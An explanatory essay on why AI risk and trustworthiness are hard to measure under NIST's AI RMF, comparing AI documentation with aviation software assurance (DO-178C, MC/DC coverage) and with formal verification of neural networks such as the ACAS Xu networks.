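# Why AI risk and trustworthiness are hard to measure, and why AI documentation falls short of software standards

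## The claim and the terms it depends on

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in a 2020 law, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The section on measuring risk identifies as a difficulty the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. An appendix on how AI differs from older software lists, among the new or increased risks, an inability to document AI practices "to the standard expected of traditionally engineered software", except in the simplest cases.

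Both remarks are short, and they are about thirty pages apart. NIST gives no worked example for either, does not say which documentation standard it has in mind, and does not describe a simple case. Together, the remarks suggest that AI documentation is weak because the measurements it should contain are weak. Whether that argument holds depends on what several ordinary-sounding words mean, and an example helps clarify them.

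Suppose a clinic receives a few thousand messages a day from patients and wants to read the urgent ones first. It could use conventional software, which people write, or generate by fixed rules, from stated requirements. One requirement might be that any message with the words "chest pain" goes to the top. Or the clinic could use a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers (its parameters) to data, in this case old messages that nurses had already sorted. Nobody writes a chest pain rule for the model, but if training goes well, it learns something that has the same effect.

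### What else makes AI risk hard to measure

NIST lists the lack of consensus on methods as one of seven measurement difficulties in its framework. Under the same heading, it warns that the institution developing a metric may build in factors unrelated to the harm, that people can game the metric or rely on it in unplanned ways, and that it may be too simple to show differences between groups or settings.

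The clinic faces the other six difficulties too. It probably bought its model or built on another company's, and the developer may measure risk differently from the clinic or not disclose its method at all. Some risks emerge only later, so someone has to notice them and work out how to measure them. A test before release can give a different result from one a year later, because systems change and some risks lie dormant. Laboratory results may not match what happens in daily use. The system may be inscrutable because its workings are opaque, its developers wrote little down, or it has inherent uncertainty. Finally, a system that replaces or assists people needs a human baseline for comparison. Here that would be the error rate of nurses who sort messages by hand, though their task is not quite the same as the model's because a nurse who is unsure can ring the patient.

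NIST's caveat to the whole list is that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. So neither a vendor claiming safety nor a critic claiming danger can cite the absence of bad measurements as evidence.

### Whether the two statements still stand

NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* has a notice that the framework is under revision, but it lists no successor to version 1.0. NIST's additions since 2023 are separate documents, including a profile on generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note on critical infrastructure (April 2026). The sentence on measurement appears word for word in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online copy of the risk section. Version 1.0, including its appendix, is still the current edition, so no new version has changed either statement.

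The next version of the framework may not do so. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST repeats that instruction in a note above the online text of its *Executive Summary* (2023). The instruction could change the passage on fairness, which refers to equality and equity, but it doesn't concern measurement or documentation. Separately, NIST has committed to formally reviewing the framework by 2028.

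The remarks date from January 2023, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then. NIST has not withdrawn or revised the remarks, but that does not show they are true.

### Risk, metrics and benchmarks

In the framework, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. NIST allows that consequences can be good or bad, but the concern here is harm. NIST calls risk a "function" of how likely a harmful event is and how severe the harm would be, but does not specify which function.

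For the clinic, one such event is the model ranking a message about a heart attack as routine, so that the patient waits too long. The probability depends on how often such messages arrive, how often the model misjudges them, and what happens after it does. A clinic where a nurse reads every message by noon runs a smaller risk than one where routine messages wait three days, even if both use the same model. Risk is therefore a property of a system in a particular use, and a developer who has never seen the clinic can know only part of it.

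A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a metric for scoring the answers. Suppose the clinic assembles a benchmark of 1,000 old messages, of which nurses judged 50 urgent. The model correctly marks 45 of those 50 as urgent but also marks 95 of the 950 routine messages as urgent. It has sorted 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that called every message routine would have an accuracy of 95% without finding any urgent messages. If the metric is instead the share of urgent messages found, the model scores 90% and that program scores zero.

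The observations are the same in both cases and only the rule differs. This is why NIST leaves the choice of metric and passing score to human judgement. It also asks that accuracy figures come with details of the test method and with realistic test sets that represent expected use. None of these numbers measures risk on its own, because the benchmark gives only the rate of missed messages in the test, and estimating the probability and severity of harm also requires facts about patients, nurses and queues.

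### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is NIST's collective name for seven properties. The middle column below condenses its descriptions and the last applies them to the clinic.

| Property | What it means | For the message sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required for a given time under given conditions | It ranks this clinic's messages correctly, and still does so next winter |
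| Safe | Under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | No patient comes to harm because an urgent message sat unread |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised access and copes with attacks and unexpected events | Nobody can jump the queue with a trick phrase, and if the model fails the messages go to a nurse |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with it can get information about the system and its outputs | Patients can find out that a model ranked their message, and who answers for a mistake |
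| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means in context | A nurse can see what pushed a message up the list |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Nobody can extract one patient's message from the model |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with harmful bias and discrimination | It does not miss more emergencies among patients who write poor English |

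The seven characteristics differ greatly in kind. Some describe what the system does, while accountability largely concerns the people and institutions around it. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. It also expects trade-offs among the characteristics, such as privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse. It calls trustworthiness a social concept that is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. A single trustworthiness score would have to put all of this on one scale, and NIST does not propose such a score.

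The definitions also don't settle what to count. NIST's definition of reliability, taken from an international standard, requires a system to perform "without failure", but the clinic still has to decide whether a failure is one missed emergency, a miss rate above 2%, or a nurse's complaint. NIST offers no such formula for fairness, because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications. Construct validity, meaning whether a score measures the property it is named for, needs separate treatment. People use "reliability" for both systems and tests, so it is clearer to speak of a system's failure rate and a measurement's repeatability, meaning whether repeating the measurement gives the same result.

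### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that the requirements and the system suit the intended use.

The clinic's keyword program passes verification but fails validation. It is required to put any message containing "chest pain" at the top of the queue. An engineer can verify that it does by pointing to the line of code responsible, running a test and recording the result. But when a patient writes that it feels as if someone is sitting on his ribs, the program files the message as routine. The program meets its requirement, but validation fails because the requirement is a poor description of what the clinic needs.

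For the trained model, even the requirement is hard to state. It would be something like "put messages that describe an emergency first", but nobody can specify in full which messages those are. If anyone could, the clinic might not need a trained model. Instead, the clinic has examples that nurses labelled, and the nurses may have disagreed with one another. NIST notes in the same appendix that the "ground truth", the correct answer against which to check an AI system, may be unavailable or may not exist. Verification then means checking only whether the model's output agrees with the labels, and whether the labels were right becomes a question for validation.

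### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the two NIST remarks fit into one argument:

1. Documentation of conventional software records evidence that the software meets each of its requirements.
2. For a trained model, that evidence has to come mainly from measuring the model's behaviour.
3. Methods for measuring risk and trustworthiness are not yet robust or verifiable.
4. So the documentation of trained models falls short of the standard for conventional software, except where premise 2 or premise 3 fails.

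This is a reconstruction. NIST asserts the conclusion and something close to the third premise, but does not state how they are linked. It hints at the second premise in the appendix. There, it writes that testers have trouble deciding what to test, because AI systems are not subject to the same controls as ordinary code, and that no one can predict or detect the side effects of these systems "beyond statistical measures".

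The first premise describes good practice. In the keyword program, a written record can link the chest-pain requirement to a line of code and to a test. Engineers call this requirements traceability, and plenty of real software lacks it. This does not refute NIST's comparison, which is with the standard *expected* of traditional software, but it does make the contrast less stark than it sounds.

The second premise includes the word "mainly" because a developer can also document where the training data came from, who reviewed them and how the training went. These records are useful and may explain a fault once someone has found it, but they do not show that the model puts emergencies first. To check that, someone has to run the model on messages and count how often it does so.

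The third premise goes beyond its source. NIST reported a lack of consensus, but good methods may exist that not everyone has adopted yet, and experts can also agree on a bad method. The argument holds only if the methods themselves are deficient: their scores do not reflect the property in question, their results change when the test is repeated, or their results do not hold outside the laboratory. Whether this is true depends on evidence, and the answer may differ among the seven properties. A clinic may be able to measure its model's miss rate rather well but have very little evidence about privacy.

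The conclusion concerns the record, not how well the system works. The trained model may catch far more emergencies than the keyword program and still have a less complete record. A clinic can still keep an honest file by following NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online handbook that accompanies the framework. It advises organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure and explain why. It also asks them to record their test sets and metrics so that others can repeat the work, and to assess how far a measurement made in one context applies to another. However, an entry reading "we could not measure this" is not evidence that the model meets a requirement.

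Poor documentation may be a cause of poor measurement as well as a result of it. NIST names missing documentation as one source of inscrutability, which makes risk harder to measure. If the company that sold the clinic its model kept no record of the training messages, the clinic cannot tell whether its 1,000 test messages were among them. A high score may then reflect memorization more than skill.

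The exceptions in step 4 suggest what NIST's "simplest of cases" could include. Premise 2 fails when a model is small enough to check by reading it. If the clinic's model only added up points for a patient's age, temperature and pulse, a doctor could check all of it on one page. Premise 3 fails when the property is narrow and people agree on how to measure it, as with the time the model takes to rank a message. The strength of NIST's claim depends largely on how many systems of practical interest fall under either exception, which is an empirical question.

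## What documentation establishes about conventional software

Passenger aircraft software is a good test of premise 1, that documentation records evidence that software meets each of its requirements, because few commercial products come with as much paperwork. Most developers of such software follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart issues as ED-12C. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C as one way to satisfy the airworthiness rules for software. Developers can propose another method if it makes the software equally safe and EASA approves it, but those who choose DO-178C must meet every objective that applies to their software.

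### From a hazard to a level

The process begins with engineers listing the aircraft's functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped working, worked wrongly, or acted when it should not. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the example of a fire in the cargo hold. An automatic system that detects and suppresses fires reduces that hazard, but the engineers must then consider how the system could fail and what new hazards it brings.

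Aircraft regulators sort failures into five categories by severity, and the tolerable probability falls as the severity rises. For a catastrophic failure, which would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, it is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Rushby shows how this figure could be derived. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, it has 100 such failures. Each must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour if none is to be expected during the life of the fleet.

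The software's design assurance level, from A to E, depends on the worst failure the software could contribute to, and it determines how many objectives apply. An objective is a result the developer has to demonstrate, such as that the software's requirements comply with those of the larger system. The table gives Rushby's counts of objectives for DO-178B, the 1992 edition, beside the counts for DO-178C.

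| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Objectives, DO-178B | Objectives, DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Above 10⁻⁵ | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

### From requirements to code

Suppose the cargo hold has two smoke detectors. A system requirement might be that the fire system, when armed, releases extinguishing gas if either detector senses smoke. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do, such as open the gas valve within two seconds of a signal from either detector. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code, for example which inputs to read and how often. A compiler then translates the code into the executable program that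 runs on the aircraft.

For requirements traceability, the team records how the items produced at each step link to those from the step before. The team can follow these links down from a requirement to check that nothing was left out, and up from a line of code to check that nothing was added without a requirement. Some requirements don't come from a higher-level one. For example, the system requirement doesn't specify reading the detectors ten times a second. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the software team must report them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, in case they create a hazard.

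The standard lists objectives but does not set out an argument that meeting them makes software safe. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructed the argument. For Level D, it has two main claims: that the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and that the executable program satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C adds the low-level requirements as an intermediate step. Level A has the same claims about the software as Level B, and every objective it adds increases confidence in the evidence.

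Both claims concern verification, not validation. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on a separate process to include everything needed for safety in the system requirements. If the system requirement had covered only one of the two detectors, a team could have met every DO-178C objective and still delivered a program that ignored the other.

### Tests and structural coverage

Testers write their tests from the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs. Even a test for every requirement can miss something, because the program may contain code that no requirement called for, such as a forgotten maintenance routine that opens the gas valve. Structural coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests have exercised, helps to find such code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision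 Coverage*, describe the three measures that the standard uses:

- **Statement coverage**, for Levels A to C: the tests run every statement at least once.
- **Decision coverage**, for Levels A and B: every decision comes out both true and false. Programmers often call this branch coverage, though DO-178C also counts logical expressions that do not lead to a branch.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage** (MC/DC), for Level A only: the tests also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

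The fire system's rule is "A and (B or C)", where A means the system is armed, B means detector 1 senses smoke, and C means detector 2 senses smoke. Four tests achieve MC/DC. Each is named by its inputs, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | A: armed | B: smoke at detector 1 | C: smoke at detector 2 | Release gas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| FTF | No | Yes | No | No |
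| TFF | Yes | No | No | No |
| TFT | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that arming the system affects the outcome. Comparing TTF with TFF shows the same for detector 1, and comparing TFT with TFF shows it for detector 2.

Weaker coverage measures would let serious mistakes through. In a simple "if armed and smoke, open the valve" program, test TTF alone achieves statement coverage by running every statement, but the program would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" in place of "and". Adding FTF achieves decision coverage, yet a program that ignored both detectors and released gas whenever it was armed would pass both tests. TFF catches that fault, and TFT catches a program that reads only detector 1.

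MC/DC can also miss faults. Suppose the programmer used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one detector senses smoke. All four tests pass, and a coverage tool reports full MC/DC. But the valve stays shut when smoke reaches both detectors, as it would in a real fire, and only the test TTT reveals this fault.

Running every combination would catch it, and three conditions need only eight tests. But each further condition doubles that number, while the minimum for MC/DC is generally one more test than the number of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that about four-fifths of the logical expressions in the code of five airborne systems had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Thirty-six independent conditions have nearly 69 billion combinations, which would take about 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. MC/DC would need about 37 tests. NASA's software engineering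 handbook accepts the same compromise, though it first advises rewriting the requirement to avoid complicated conditions.

Structural coverage is a measure of how thorough a set of tests is, not a method of testing. When it shows that no test has run a line of code, the team has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may have no purpose. Any new test must still come from a requirement, because a tester who works from the code tends to assume that whatever it does is correct. Rushby notes that this usefully pushes teams to write detailed requirements, since tests written from requirements can reach every condition in the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

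### Versions, faults and reviewers

Test results are evidence only about the version of a program that was tested, even if a team later changes just one line. Configuration control addresses this by giving every requirement, source file and test an identifier and a version, designating approved sets of them as baselines, and allowing changes only through a recorded procedure. When a developer modifies software that EASA has approved, the agency expects an analysis of what the change affects and how much the developer must verify again.

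Problem reports record known faults and what the team did about them. They matter most when someone reuses old software, because EASA expects the developer to resolve any reported problem that could affect safety in the new installation. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its own engineers, lists 22 kinds of item that DO-178C covers, including plans, trace data, the program itself, and a summary of how the work complied with the plans.

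For some objectives, the standard requires someone other than the author to do the checking. At Level B, for example, this applies to the check that the code complies with its low-level requirements. Projects also have outside oversight, although in the United States many of the reviewers work for the manufacturer. According to Rushby, the FAA approves these engineers, and they review the project at set stages. He concedes that this may look like a conflict of interest, but they know the system better than an outsider would, and there are more of them than the agency could employ.

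ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has many requirements about correct software, much like DO-178C. Unlike DO-178C, it also contains its own process for assessing hazards and requires a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for its use. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that the hazard assessment is narrow. For example, the standard covers how a carmaker designs electronic stability control but not the decision whether to fit it, which may matter more for safety.

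### The objection that standards certify a process

None of these records contains a measured failure rate. Graydon and Holloway write that no objective in DO-178C directly measures how software affects safety, or even how correct it is. The objectives cover things an assessor can check, such as whether someone reviewed the requirements. Graydon and Holloway see little evidence that DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 (a general standard for industrial systems) works, and no agreement on what "works" would mean.

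The tolerable probability of failure is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but DO-178B has only one more objective at Level A, and DO-178C only two. Level A also requires more independent checking, but nobody has shown that these additions make failures a hundred times rarer. Rushby calls the mismatch a conundrum and says it has received little attention.

No test programme could run long enough to measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours. *The Use of Formal Methods* cites the lack of a practical statistical method as one reason standards regulate the development process more than the product. Standards can't be compared by counting faults either, because, as Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) observe in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, good safety-critical software should have no faults left to find when it is finished and should not fail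 in service.

The safety record is some evidence that the standards work, though it is weaker evidence since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, and terrain-warning software had largely eliminated a type of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths. In the 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The main fault lay in what the designers had asked the software to do, which DO-178C takes as given.

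A good safety record also doesn't prove that the standard produced it. Rushby lists other possible reasons: the industry investigates accidents thoroughly, aircraft change slowly, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. Graydon and Holloway add that careful developers might produce both good paperwork and safe software, with neither causing the other.

In a mailing-list post, *Standards and Reform*, Ladkin (2015) replied to a suggestion that standards should include only procedures with empirical support. He wrote ironically that risk analysis would then have to go too, because he could think of no system that anyone had built both with and without it to compare the results. This is a fair answer to anyone who would discard the standards, but it doesn't provide empirical support for the procedures in them.

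A more constructive answer to the conundrum is to ask how likely it is that the software has no faults at all. Let *p* be that probability, and let *f* be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. If flights are independent, then:

P(no failure in *n* flights) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but *p* stays the same. If *p* is 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never fails, however long the fleet flies. More evidence of correctness could therefore justify more confidence in safety, even though none of the objectives includes a failure rate. The weak point is *p*, which Rushby describes as a subjective probability. It must also be judged against the requirements the software should have had, because a program can meet its written requirements perfectly and still crash an aircraft. Rushby and colleagues proposed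 experiments to test this theory, which explains how the standard could work but doesn't show that it does.

### How much the records let an outsider check

The records do not establish a failure rate, but they may still be worth having because they let an outsider inspect the reasoning from requirement to code. Suppose a fire breaks out in an aircraft's hold and both detectors sense smoke, but the system releases no extinguishing gas. An investigator can start from the requirement, which specifies "either detector", and follow the link to the line of code. There the investigator finds an exclusive "or", which releases gas only when exactly one detector senses smoke. The test records show that nobody tried smoke at both detectors, and the configuration records show which other aircraft carry the same version. The investigator can do this without trusting the developer's account or knowing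 how often the software fails.

There are limits to what an outsider can check. The software records can be traced back only as far as the system requirements, and Rushby writes that most software errors come from wrong requirements. Holloway and Graydon also repeatedly found no explanation of why meeting a given set of objectives was enough. The committee behind the standard broadly agreed on which objectives were needed but agreed much less on why. Checking also requires access to the records, and while EASA can demand any record it needs to confirm compliance, a passenger cannot.

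Fenton and Neil (1998) wrote in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* that assessors should be able to determine objectively whether a system complies with a standard, and that the standard should give users and society some assurance. DO-178C meets the first criterion fairly well, despite complaints that some assessors are more lenient than others. The assurance it gives the public rests partly on expert judgement and a good safety record.

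Most commercial software has no record like this, and no regulator demands one for a word processor or a phone game. Aviation standards also require much less when less is at stake. Level D software, for example, has 26 objectives and no structural coverage requirement. It is therefore fair to compare AI with conventional software only when the systems could do similar harm. It would be reasonable to ask for something close to Level A documents if a trained model controlled the fire system, but not for a film recommender.

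Premise 1 holds in a narrower form. Good documentation of conventional software provides evidence, requirement by requirement, that the program does what its requirements ask. It doesn't prove that the requirements are right or that failures are as rare as they need to be. Aviation specialists do not assume that trained models can meet even this standard as written. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report, still recommends new standards for these models.

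On the evidence from aviation, NIST's "standard expected of traditionally engineered software" means that a competent outsider with access to the records can do four things:

1. Find written requirements, specific enough to check, that come from an analysis of what could go wrong.
2. Follow each requirement to the parts of the program that meet it, and follow each part of the program back to a requirement.
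3. See how someone checked each requirement, what the result was, and how much of the program the tests exercised.
4. Identify the exact version to which this evidence applies, its known faults, and what the developer verified again after each change.

Documentation should have more detail and independent checking when a failure could cause more harm. The standard does not require a demonstrated failure rate, so the lack of one does not by itself make a trained model fall short.

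## Why trained models break that chain, and the simple cases where it holds

Suppose the engineers of the cargo fire system replace its two smoke detectors with a camera and train a model to decide whether a picture of the hold shows smoke. The system is still required to release gas if there is smoke while it is armed. An outsider can still identify the exact version on each aircraft, because the team can keep the model's parameters in a file under configuration control. But the team will find it much harder to give that outsider detailed requirements, links from those requirements to the program, or a useful measure of how thorough the tests were.

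### Requirements made of examples

For the camera model, low-level requirements would have to state which patterns of pixels count as smoke, including in poor light, with dust on the lens or with mist from a crate of chilled fish. As with the clinic's urgent messages, nobody can write all of that down, so the team collects pictures and labels each one "smoke" or "no smoke". These labels give the right answer only for the pictures in the collection. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

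Missing requirements also become harder to notice. A reviewer who reads twenty written requirements may realise that none mentions battery fires, but a reviewer with 50,000 labelled pictures has to think of battery fires first and then search for them.

Sometimes the correct answer is unknown. Engineers who light a fire in a test hold can be sure that the picture shows smoke. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes networks from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Engineers can learn the true answer only if the component runs until it fails, and maintenance is meant to replace it before then.

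### Parameters that answer to no single requirement

The camera model would probably be a neural network, which consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them all together, and almost any of them can affect the answer for almost any picture.

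The team could correctly link the smoke requirement to every parameter in the file, but the link would be useless. The upward links, from parameters to requirements, fail too. In conventional software, a forgotten maintenance routine has its own lines of code, and a reviewer can ask which requirement they serve. If the camera model has learned to treat the glare of an inspector's torch as smoke, that behavior is stored in the same parameters as everything else it does. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the same gap, in which the machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace that design directly to what the system is for.

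Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA's guidance expects a different kind of link, in which developers trace each version of a model back through its training runs to the raw data. Such a record could lead an investigator to a batch of mislabelled torch pictures, but it does not show which part of the network meets which requirement. It also doesn't help much after a repair, because retraining the model with better pictures may change every parameter, so the team cannot confine its new tests to one part of the program.

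### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage loses its value because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the activation function for each neuron, so one picture runs every statement. If the programmer wrote the ReLU as an "if", a picture that makes some neurons positive and others negative also takes both branches. That "if" has only one condition, so the same picture achieves even full MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A software. The parameters count as data, so a network with random parameters would also get full coverage.

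Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. It is the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated above a chosen threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for some test input) ÷ (number of neurons)

In one set of experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of each network but activated at most about a third of its neurons. A testing tool then searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, some in networks for steering cars.

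The errors may come more from the search for disagreement than from the coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) made this argument after finding no strong correlation, on ordinary test inputs, between coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea more directly by altering methods of generating test inputs so that they also raised neuron coverage. The resulting inputs exposed fewer faults, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers.

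This is unsurprising, because the team can ask why an untested line of code is there but can't usefully ask the same about neuron 212, which no requirement ever called for. Activating each neuron once also tests little of how neurons act together. A handful of tests may be enough to activate every neuron in a network of 300 ReLU neurons at least once, but the network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

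### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Suppose the team trains the camera model five times, from five random starting points, and each version correctly labels 99% of the test pictures. One version may respond to the texture of smoke and another to the way smoke hides the back wall of the hold. If an airline stacks its cargo higher, the cargo could hide the back wall and cause the second version to report a fire when there is none. Neither the requirement nor the test pictures give the team a reason to prefer one of these two versions, and the team may not know that they differ.

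D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data from the same source. The researchers trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training pictures. The 50 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded ones, such as pixelated pictures. Similarly, networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease matched one another on the usual test set but differed on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

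Two conventional programs can also pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere, as the exclusive "or" in the fire system showed. Someone who read that line of code could see the mistake, but reading the parameters of two networks would not reveal which one depends on the back wall. D'Amour and colleagues sensibly recommended extra tests designed around the intended use, but these also rely on measuring behaviour.

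### A network whose properties people can prove

An alternative to sampling a network's behaviour is to prove that it obeys a requirement for every input in some range. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a table of more than two gigabytes that scored each possible manoeuvre in each situation. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs and handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

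| Input | Symbol | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder" | ρ | feet |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from one's own heading | θ | radians |
| Heading of the intruder, measured from one's own heading | ψ | radians |
| Own speed | *v*own | feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | *v*int | feet per second |

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no need to turn), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 parameters and 300 ReLU neurons, arranged in six hidden layers of 50.

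Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that these networks should have. One covers an intruder that is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and *v*own ≥ 980 and *v*int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

At those speeds the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second, so advice to carry on as before would be absurd. The property is a proper requirement because it is specific and anyone can check whether a given output violates it. The range contains far too many combinations of distance, angle and speed for testing to establish that the property holds, but Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, can establish this.

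The solver looks for a counterexample, which is any input in the range that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. The solver writes the network as a set of equations, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that everything in them except the activation functions is linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, handles the linear part easily. But each ReLU is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative, and the equations are linear only after the solver has fixed one of these cases for every neuron. Trying every combination for 300 neurons would mean solving up to 2³⁰⁰ linear problems.

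A toy network from the *Reluplex* paper shows how to avoid most of that work. It has one input *x*, two hidden neurons and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose the property is that *y* is never negative when *x* lies between 0 and 1. Two neurons with two cases each give four combinations. But *x* is at least 0, so the first neuron can always count as active, and −*x* is at most 0, so the second always contributes nothing. One combination remains, in which *y* = *x*. The solver finds no *x* that is both negative and between 0 and 1, which proves the property.

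Reluplex also computes such bounds for the larger networks. When the bounds don't settle whether a neuron is active, it treats the neuron's sum and its output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one by one as it searches, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when repairs to a neuron keep failing. If one case leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other. Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks on which they tried it. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time a solver needs can be expected to grow explosively in some cases.

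The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave solvers 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Three solvers settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample is useful in a record because an engineer can replay the exact situation and must decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

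For an outsider, a proof of this kind replaces part of the broken chain. It connects a written requirement to the whole network and covers every input in the stated range, which even good tests of conventional software rarely do. It doesn't restore the upward link, since nobody can say what the network does outside the ten properties. The proof also covers only one piece of advice at a time. Proving that two aircraft stay apart over the next minute would also require a model of how they move and whether they follow the advice.

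### What solvers can handle

The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by current standards. The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues run shows how much further the methods reach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 results list 13 solvers. The most successful, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

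| Problem set, 2026 | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Problems | Settled by the best solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |

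Competition scores are a poor guide to how often a solver would succeed in practice, because the people who propose the problems choose how hard they are. For example, the proposers of the CIFAR-100 set removed problems that a basic method could already solve. Still, the results in the third row show that the number of inputs and the width of their ranges can matter more than the number of parameters. Those networks are up to 5,000 times larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range, and solvers settled all but one problem.

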